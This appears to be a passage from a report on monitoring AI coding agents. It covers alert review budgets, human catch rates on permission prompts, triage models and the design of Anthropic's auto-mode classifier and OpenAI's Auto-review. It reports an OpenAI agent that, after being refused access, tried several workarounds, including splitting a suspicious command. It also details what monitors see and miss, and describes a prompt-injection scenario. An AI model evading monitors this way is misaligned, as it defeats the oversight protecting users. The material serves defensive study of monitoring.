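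Other figures are higher but rely mostly on estimates. For *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers and code reviewers at Tencent, who estimated that checking a static-analysis warning once takes about 10 minutes. A second person rechecks each warning that the first considers false, so a false alarm takes about 20 minutes and a real bug about 10. *SherAgent* (2026) reports 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity security alert, based on a study with ten practitioners.

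Follow-up can cost far more than the first look. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that, according to SOC operators, a first-level analyst spends about 10 minutes on an alert and a second-level analyst up to two hours. If half of the alerts go to the second level and take two hours there, the average alert takes 70 minutes, 60 of them on follow-up, and costs about $80 at $70 an hour.

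Many industry figures measure elapsed time, including the time an alert spends waiting, so they don't show how much work it takes to check one. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which models the costs of a security operations center, found no standard way to measure that work. It assumes that initial triage takes 20% of the effort, analysis 50% and documentation 30%. If that is roughly right, a tool that only speeds up analysis can save at most about half of the effort.

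### How many alerts a team can read

A team's review budget is the number of alerts it has time to read, or the hours its analysts have for review divided by the hours each alert takes. Review hours are fewer than paid hours because analysts also hand over shifts and write reports. *Ask Me Anything* (2017) puts alert triage at half of a SOC analyst's time. That is four hours of an eight-hour shift, enough for 24 alerts at 10 minutes each.

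The hypothetical company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day gets 408 alerts a day, about 8 of them real. Reading them all would take 68 hours, which is a day's work for 17 analysts. Two analysts could read 48. If they picked those at random, they would see about one real alert a day, so the company would detect 10% of its dangerous actions even though the monitor's recall is 83%.

Now suppose a higher threshold cuts the monitor's recall to 60% and its false-positive rate from 0.4% to 0.04%. It then raises 46 alerts a day, 6 of them real, and the two analysts can read them all. They see six times as many dangerous actions as before, even though the monitor's recall is lower. If the monitor scores its alerts, the analysts can get much the same effect by reading the 48 highest-scoring ones. The useful measure for a reporting monitor is therefore its recall within the review budget.

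Reviewers make mistakes too. In Bono's trial, analysts without AI caught 79% of the malicious emails. At that rate, the two analysts would recognize about five of the six real alerts, and fewer if their attention declined over a day of reviewing mostly harmless alerts.

Network security has the same problem on a much larger scale. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) calculates that a detector checking every packet on a busy network could produce 442,000 false alerts an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst-hour, each shift would need about 37,000 analysts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 115 million alerts that one security operations center received over four years. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) gives what appear to be that study's results: 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true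 attacks, 27% were failed attempts and 49% were benign triggers. Even on the quietest day, spending 10 minutes on each alert would take 4,000 hours and turn up two or three alerts about true attacks.

### A test with a fixed review budget

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured recall within a review budget for false successes, the paper's term for runs in which the agent tells the user that it has finished the task when it has not. For example, an airline's agent may announce a $686 refund that does not exist in the database. Advani identified 616 false successes in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs from a public benchmark that checks the final state of the database.

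The study compared two ways of choosing runs for people to review. One was a small statistical detector, trained on labeled runs, that checks which words and word pairs occur. The other used language models to judge whether the agent had completed the task. The strongest judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, given each run without its closing message.

| Share of runs flagged | Detector's recall | Detector's precision | Judge's recall | Judge's precision |
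|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

With 10% of runs flagged, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%, though half of the detector's flags were wrong. These figures exaggerate the difference, since they imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. The area under the ROC curve is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on how common false successes are. It was 0.83 for the detector and 0.64 for the judge, so the detector was still clearly better.

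The judges tended to treat an agent's confident language as evidence of success. The detector had the advantage of training on labeled runs from the same benchmark, but this did not carry over well to other kinds of task. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its area under the curve fell below 0.7. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

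Reviewers have to check more runs to find each false success as they work through the detector's flags. In 1,000 runs with about 69 false successes, the first 50 flagged runs include about 36 of them, the next 50 include 14 more, and the 100 after that include another 12. A reviewer therefore checks 1.4 runs per false success found in the first group, 3.6 in the second, and about 8 in the third. Whether the third group is worth checking depends on how much harm a missed false success would do.

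### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company described the system in March 2026, after five months of use. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, it assigns the session a category and a severity level and sends suspicious cases to people. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mainly in custom or local set-ups.

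In those five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming. In one case, an agent that had been refused access tried several ways around the restriction, including splitting a suspicious command into smaller pieces, before it complied. OpenAI then changed an instruction that had encouraged this behavior, which made similar incidents rarer but did not end them.

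A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. At 20 minutes each, they would take a little over two hours a day to check, so people could read them all. The volume also limits the false-positive rate, since even if every moderate alert had been wrong, the monitor would have raised a false one in at most about 1 in 10,000 sessions.

The alert volume is not enough to calculate precision, because Tarre does not report how many alerts were correct. An alert about a staged attack in the deliberate tests is a correct detection, but it is weak evidence of precision on ordinary work. Tarre also gives no count of low-severity alerts, so the total review work may have been larger.

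Recall is even less certain. Few alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed most of their misbehavior. The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, which is encouraging, but the incidents employees notice may also be the easiest to detect. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic.

### Making alerts cheaper to check

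Grouping similar alerts lets one decision settle many. *Carbon Filter* (2024), a system in commercial use, groups security alerts by the commands that set them off. On customers' data, it removed 82% of false alerts and misclassified at most 0.1% of malicious ones. This method would suit agents that repeat the same cleanup command every night. It helps less with new situations, and more than half of the 596 security alerts in *SherAgent*'s sample had no precedent.

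A good ranking directs a team's limited reading time to the alerts most worth reading. *CT0* (2026) combined 1.6 million alerts into about 47,000 groups and tested which attacks a team would see if it could read only a quarter of the groups. Ranking the groups by their number of alerts found 42.4% of the attack groups. An AI model's ranking found 6.0%, while a random choice would find about 25%. The model was given little information besides the type of alert and rough counts, so the result does not show that AI ranking fails in general. Teams also rank by severity, which measures how bad an alert would be if it were real. A severe alert can still be very unlikely to be real, so a good ranking considers both severity and likelihood.

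The monitor can also attach evidence. For the deleted branches, it could quote the user's request beside the command and list the branches affected, so that the analyst wouldn't have to search the session. In Bono's trial, analysts with an AI agent's help found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when the agent made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many under more pessimistic assumptions. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to shortening the queue to the emails that the agent considered malicious, and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. But all the analysts had the collected evidence in front of them, so the trial did not measure how much time analysts save when the evidence is gathered for them.

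### Letting an AI model triage first

An AI model can read every alert and pass on only those that seem real. This saves the most time, but the model may discard real alerts before anyone sees them.

Results from security operations vary widely. In a working security operations center (SOC), Turcotte and colleagues' system reduced the alerts shown to analysts by 61% over six months, with a miss rate of 1.36%. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an AI investigator that missed 14 of 475 real incidents and rejected 73% of the false alarms. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five existing approaches on 1,247 alerts, and even the best dismissed 40.4% of the attacks. A redesigned system dismissed 3.1% while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

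Du and colleagues tested several methods of filtering out false alarms at Tencent, using 433 static-analysis warnings, 105 of them real bugs. The most accurate method, LLM4PFA, has a language model check whether the program can actually reach the reported error. Depending on the model, it removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and discarded 12% to 25% of the real bugs. With Claude Opus 4, it would leave about 112 warnings to read, cutting the first round of review from 72 hours to 19. The 433 model checks would cost about $52, but the method would discard 13 real bugs, or one for every four hours saved.

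In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) used agents that can search the code before deciding whether a warning is a false alarm. On real Java projects, one agent running on GPT-5 removed 93% of the false alarms but also discarded two-thirds of the real flaws. The same agent running on DeepSeek Chat kept all the real flaws but removed only 39% of the false alarms. On a sample of 50 newer warnings about C and C++ code, a different agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 removed 21 of the 22 false alarms and discarded 1 of the 28 real warnings.

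Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that discarding a warning is harder than confirming one, because a model can confirm a bug by finding one way to trigger it but has to rule out every way before it can safely dismiss the warning. In one of their examples, a program checks that a number is no larger than 16 before using it to fill a list of 16 items. An attacker can pass the check with a huge negative number, which becomes 17 when the program stores it in a smaller format. An earlier AI filter and human reviewers had both overlooked this bug.

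In their system, EVIDENT, the language model writes a small test program around the suspicious code, and a conventional analyzer then examines that program for all possible inputs. EVIDENT discards a warning only if the analyzer rules out the error and the test program passes checks for missing relevant inputs, so the language model does not make the decision. Li and colleagues compared EVIDENT with OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 200 warnings from Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs.

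| Study | Triage method | False alarms removed | Real bugs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |
| Du and colleagues | LLM4PFA with GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |
| Xiong and Zhang | OpenHands with GPT-5, Java | 93% | 67% |
| Xiong and Zhang | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, C and C++ | 95% | 4% |
| Li and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 78% | 45% |
| Li and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.5, told to avoid misses | 77% | 28% |
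| Li and colleagues | EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 | 64% | 0% |

The studies used different warnings, so only rows that share a data set are directly comparable. Telling Codex to avoid misses saved 7 real bugs and added only one false alarm, a clear improvement, but it still discarded 11 of the 40 real bugs. EVIDENT discarded none, but that result is less certain than it looks. With only 40 real bugs, a method that discards up to about 7% of them could plausibly lose none, and the researchers had developed EVIDENT's checks on the same 200 warnings.

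Losses like these are easy to overlook when real alerts are rare. Suppose the hypothetical company adds a triage model that removes 98% of false alerts and discards 25% of real ones. The company's 408 daily alerts fall to about 14, of which 6 are real, and one analyst can read them in under two and a half hours. The model dismisses the other 394, including two that flagged dangerous actions. Because 99.5% of the dismissed alerts are harmless, a manager who spot-checks a few will probably find nothing wrong.

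Having people recheck dismissed alerts may not help much if they can see the model's verdict. Bono deliberately gave some malicious emails a verdict of "not malicious". Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without AI. A company that wants to know what its triage model dismisses should therefore hide the verdicts from the people who check, and give them a sample large enough to include some alerts about real threats.

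Triage can also lose alerts through ordinary software failures. *QASecClaw* (2026), a system for filtering security warnings, keeps the whole batch if the model times out or returns an unreadable answer. Such a failure then adds to the reviewers' work but doesn't hide a real flaw.

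## How people respond when most alerts are harmless

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command that could do damage. This permission prompt is a very simple reporting monitor. It alerts the user to every action of a certain kind, such as any command that reaches outside a sandbox (a restricted area of the computer), whether or not the action is dangerous. It therefore misses no actions of that kind, but nearly all its alerts are for harmless ones.

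The OpenAI paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user with a prompt, but an AI reviewer judged them instead and refused 7. If those 7 were exactly the actions that deserved refusal, the prompts would have had a precision of about 1%. The reviewer sometimes refuses acceptable actions and approves ones it should refuse, so the true precision could be higher or lower.

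An approval prompt protects users only if they say no when an action is dangerous. Their catch rate, the share of flagged dangerous actions they stop, can be far below 100%.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish two responses to an alarm system. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. A developer complies with an agent monitor by examining what it flags, and relies on it by doing other work while it is silent. In the simplest theory, false alarms reduce compliance because they make an alert weaker evidence of a problem, and misses reduce reliance because they make silence weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

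*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this theory on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group had no alarm. The others had an alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and they knew in advance what kind of error, if any, to expect.

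| Alarm | Its recall | Its precision | Failures that people reported | Normal trials that people reported as failures | Time to respond to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 96% | 7% | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 100% | 56% | 93% | 30% | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 20% | 100% | 96% | 18% | 0.37 s |

The students with the false-alarm-prone system still acted on 93% of true alarms, but they took four times as long as those with a perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than the students who had no alarm. The miss-prone system did not reduce compliance. Students using it watched the gauge themselves and found 95% of the failures it missed, so they reported the same share of failures as the group with the perfect alarm.

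This extra watching made people worse at the joystick task. Their average tracking error was 182 with the miss-prone alarm, compared with 98 with a perfect alarm and 131 with no alarm. It was 243 with the false-alarm-prone system, even though the researchers measured it only before any alarm had sounded. False alarms therefore damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses damaged only reliance. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance, since each group had only seven or eight people.

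Other experiments had different results for compliance. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings. That paper also cites simulator studies in which compliance changed little with the false alarm rate. In one study, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

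Relying too much on a monitor is also dangerous. In *The message matters*, people searching medical images missed more cancers when a computer aid advised against calling the patient back than when it advised doing so. Users of a monitor that rarely raises an alarm may likewise stop checking what it lets through.

The 93% compliance in Dixon and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence of how people respond to permission prompts. More than half of the alarms were correct, and checking one took a second or two. The experiment did not test how people respond to an alarm that is wrong 99 times out of 100.

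### Rare targets are easy to overlook

People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff later cited these results in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

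For someone who reads alerts, the monitor's precision is how often a target appears. Reading alerts from a monitor with 2% precision is a search for rare targets, which is harder than reading alerts from one with 50% precision. The rarity of dangerous actions among everything the agent does matters only through its effect on precision.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that people miss rare targets because they fail to see them. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Observers without that key missed 10% of the tools when half of the images had one and 31% when 2% did. Those with it missed 4% and 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many observers had evidently noticed the tool just after pressing "absent" out of habit. A developer who approves a prompt by reflex may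 also notice the mistake just afterward, but the command may already have run.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports misses by experts that habitual key presses are less likely to explain. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital, where about 1% of cases then showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

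The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But the radiologists missed more cancers when they believed that real patients depended on them, so low motivation probably doesn't explain the misses. They also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% of healthy cases, against 27% in the laboratory). This fits the idea that people demand more evidence before reporting something rare, but the difference could be due to chance.

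Detection can fall much further for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

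Anthropic measured the catch rate for permission prompts directly and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automatic classifier would replace most prompts for many users. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no harm. The classifier, a blocking monitor, judged the same commands.

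The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The published counts are enough to reconstruct how their decisions overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those that it allowed. If they had checked everything the classifier allowed, the number of commands caught would have risen from 937 to 943.

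Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Other possible reasons include habits from earlier work, low stakes and commands that were hard to read.

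The low stakes are a serious limitation. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command couldn't damage anything of their own. Developers might look harder at a command that could delete their own database. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Real overeager actions often look like reasonable steps toward the user's goal, which could make them harder to catch.

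Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result to justify changing a default. The company reported no false-positive rate for either side of the experiment, and a catch rate alone can't show which side has better judgment, because a tester who refused every prompt would have caught every dangerous command. Still, a difference of 75 percentage points is far too large to be chance, and these flaws would have to be severe to reverse it.

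In an earlier post, Anthropic conceded that its classifier, which then missed 17% of real overeager actions, was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measures what testers typically did, which may be much worse than what a careful reviewer could do.

Data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of at least production-level severity, such as deleting rows from a production database, that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did.

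### Approvals, broad rules and bypass modes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence for this, because a perfectly attentive user would approve about 99% of prompts if 99% of them concerned harmless actions. Plans are also different, since rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes. A long run of approvals doesn't show that the user trusts the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

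Users' settings are better evidence, because people have to change them deliberately. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. Almost half of users had therefore effectively switched off the prompts for shell commands if these are shares of all users, or about a quarter if they are shares of the users with rules. At some point, 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

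At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues saw similar habits among Codex users. They report that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced restrictions, and that a sizable minority in the company's internal traffic allowed every command that begins with "python". One user's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off. Users also approve commands without fully understanding them, because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both. The researchers give no catch rate for human reviewers, so their observations support Anthropic's account of the workarounds but not the 13.6% figure.

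Hospital staff work around alarms too. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews research on devices that track patients' vital signs. Of 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Frequent false or unhelpful alerts interrupted staff and added to their work. Some staff came to ignore alarms, including ones that could mean a patient was getting worse, and in some cases disabled them or avoided using them. The review counts studies, so it does not measure what share of real emergencies staff missed as a result.

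Agents can damage files when users skip permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Because the collection includes only incidents, it can't show how often automatic approval ends badly.

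*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Some failures that people attribute to fatigue may therefore come from prompts that even an attentive reader couldn't judge. Users of static analyzers have likewise misunderstood correct warnings, and in at least one case better wording solved the problem.

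People who turn off prompts may still pay attention to the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users enable automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. Watching this way could catch an agent heading in the wrong direction, but it is too slow to stop a single command that runs in under a second.

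### Do fewer and clearer prompts help?

If harmless prompts wear people down, removing them should raise the catch rate. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment that allows a rough check of this. Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

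One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions, so 39% of its prompts concerned overreach. For a second group, an AI model allowed 8 harmless actions and passed on the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, which raised the precision of the prompts to 70%. The higher precision did not increase the share of overreach that was blocked, which was 59.6% in the first group and 53.9% in the second.

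Yan did not set out to test this comparison, and the small difference could be due to chance. Even the less precise prompts were far more precise than those of a real coding agent, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The result suggests that the benefit of higher precision may level off, but it doesn't rule out a large benefit from raising precision from 1% to 20%.

Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved, and overreach was common enough that people could expect it. Some approvals that count as failures were probably deliberate. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Only 21% let it announce publicly that they were traveling.

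A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the prompts came, they approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the first group and 46% in the second. They still felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

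Over longer periods, reviewers of AI-written code become more lenient. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten changes proposed by coding agents on GitHub, 11,429 reviews in all over seven months. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The proposed changes did not get smaller. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

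Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure the quality of their code.

Even people who make an effort can check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often not the ones that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. Reviewers' catch rate therefore has to be measured, not inferred from their confidence.

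### The recall of monitor and person together

When a monitor alerts a person, a dangerous action is stopped only if the monitor flags it and the person then recognizes the danger in time. The recall of the whole system is therefore

combined recall = *R* × *c*,

where *R* is the monitor's recall and *c* is the person's catch rate on the dangerous actions that the monitor flags. For a permission prompt, *R* is close to 100% for the actions it covers, so combined recall is roughly the catch rate. With testers like Anthropic's, that is 13.6%. If a quarter of sessions also bypass the prompts, and those sessions are as dangerous as the rest, it falls to about 10%.

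The hypothetical company's monitor has a recall of 83%. If its analysts recognized 79% of the real dangers, as analysts did with malicious emails in the phishing trial, combined recall would be 66%. If they recognized only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it would be 11%. A monitor with perfect recall would only raise these figures to 79% and 13.6%, so the company would gain much more from finding out how well its analysts recognize real dangers than from improving the monitor's recall.

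The monitor also affects *c*, because its precision determines how many harmless alerts people read for each real one. The higher threshold considered earlier would cut the company's recall from 83% to 60% but raise its precision from 2% to 13%. Even if the analysts had time to read every alert at either threshold, the higher one would stop more dangerous actions if it raised their catch rate by a factor of more than 83/60 (about 1.4), for example from 40% to 56%.

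The evidence does not settle whether such a rise is likely. Radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues found 88% of the cancers when half of the cases had one and 70% when about 1% did, a factor of 1.26. With a rise of that size, the company would do better to keep the lower threshold, as long as the analysts could read every alert. The factor was about 3.4 in the airport game, comparing the more common items with the rarest, and also about 3.4 for Anthropic's testers, comparing early in a session with after 50 prompts. Cutting false alarms therefore probably helps most when people have nearly stopped looking, and it may lose more detections than it gains when they still examine each alert carefully.

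A company can measure its own catch rate by planting test alerts among the real ones. Airport security does something similar with its Threat Image Projection system, which adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tracks how many each screener finds. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) show that planted targets can also improve detection. Their 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of the real trials. The students found more of the Ts in the real trials when the researchers added 50 extra trials with feedback. A T appeared in every extra trial for about half of the students, and in half of the extra trials for the rest.

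Further experiments suggest that the extra targets help mainly by making targets seem more common. Other remedies have worked less well. Making people wait before they answer did not eliminate the effect, and studies disagree about whether a second reader helps.

The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When students had to look for both a T and an O, practice finding one did little to help them find the other. Test alerts about deleted branches might therefore do little to help an analyst notice an agent copying passwords to an outside server. The tests would need to cover each kind of danger the company cares about.

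## Monitors that block actions automatically

A blocking monitor's errors take effect before anyone corrects them, so a miss lets a dangerous action run and a false alarm stops work the user wanted. Two widely used coding agents have such monitors. Anthropic's Claude Code has an auto mode that checks most commands before they run, and OpenAI's Codex has Auto-review, which checks actions that would leave a sandbox. Both agents carry on after a block, so most false blocks do little harm.

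### Which actions auto mode checks

Auto mode lets most actions through without checking them with an AI model. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then lets the agent read files and edit them inside the project folder, apart from a few protected files. The classifier, the AI model that acts as the monitor, checks nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

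Reading a file changes nothing, and a developer can use version control to review and undo edits to the project. In the session with the old branches, the agent can therefore open the test file and edit two lines without a check, but the classifier checks the command that deletes the branches. Anthropic designed auto mode to block that command because the request was vague and the deletion is hard to undo.

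Auto mode also suspends the broad rules that many users wrote to avoid permission prompts, such as one allowing every command that begins with "python". If those rules stayed active, the classifier would never receive the commands that can do the most damage. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, still apply. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

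An agent can also hand part of its task to a subagent, a second agent that works on its own. Inside the subagent's session, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's request, so anything the main agent asks for looks authorized. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote. It then checks the subagent's actions as they come, and reviews the whole record at the end in case the subagent read something that hijacked it. By then the actions have run, so a flag only adds a warning to the subagent's report.

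### What the classifier receives

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls.

Without the explanations, the agent can't mislead the classifier by, for example, claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. Removing the results keeps out prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a file or web page to take control of an agent. Suppose a planted note causes the agent to try to send a file of passwords to an outside address. The classifier can still block this without seeing the note, because the user never asked the agent to send passwords anywhere. A separate program scans the results for injections and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

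When Anthropic included explanations and results in the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, possibly because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The chosen design also has a drawback. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

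The classifier is instructed to judge an action by what it would do, regardless of how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user specifically approves it. If the classifier blocks a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, the user can't clear it by writing "you can force-push", because that message doesn't name the branch. This strictness should reduce mistakes about consent, which caused most of the misses Anthropic examined, but it probably also leads to some false blocks.

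Since the launch, Anthropic has given the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic reports that after these changes, the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% in tests by Apollo Research, an outside safety company. Anthropic does not give false-positive rates from before and after the changes, so some of the improvement may have come from making the classifier stricter rather than better informed.

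### A fast check and a reasoning check

The classifier judges an action in one or two passes. A fast check answers yes or no without any reasoning and errs toward blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model goes over the same material again, reasons step by step, and decides. Anthropic published error rates for the fast check alone and for the two together:

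| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check reviews only the actions that the fast check flags, so its error rates can be calculated from the table. Of 1,000 harmless actions, the fast check flags 85, and the reasoning check upholds 4 of those flags and clears the other 81, or about 95%. Of 1,000 overeager actions, the fast check flags 934, and the reasoning check upholds 830 and wrongly clears 104, or about 11% of those flagged. For the synthetic data theft, it wrongly clears only 4% of the flagged actions.

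An overeager action is about 11 times as likely as a harmless one to set off the fast check (93.4% against 8.5%). Once flagged, it is about 19 times as likely to be blocked by the reasoning check (89% against 4.7%). Multiplying the two gives the factor of about 207 that the whole monitor achieves. On the hypothetical company's day of 100,000 actions, assuming the classifier judges them all, the counts are:

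| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the fast check | 10 | 99,990 |
| Flagged and passed to the reasoning check | 9.3 | 8,499 |
| Blocked | 8.3 | 400 |

Without the reasoning check, the company would stop about one more dangerous action a day but have about 8,100 more false blocks. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a session with 25 judged actions, all harmless, would rise from 10% to 89%.

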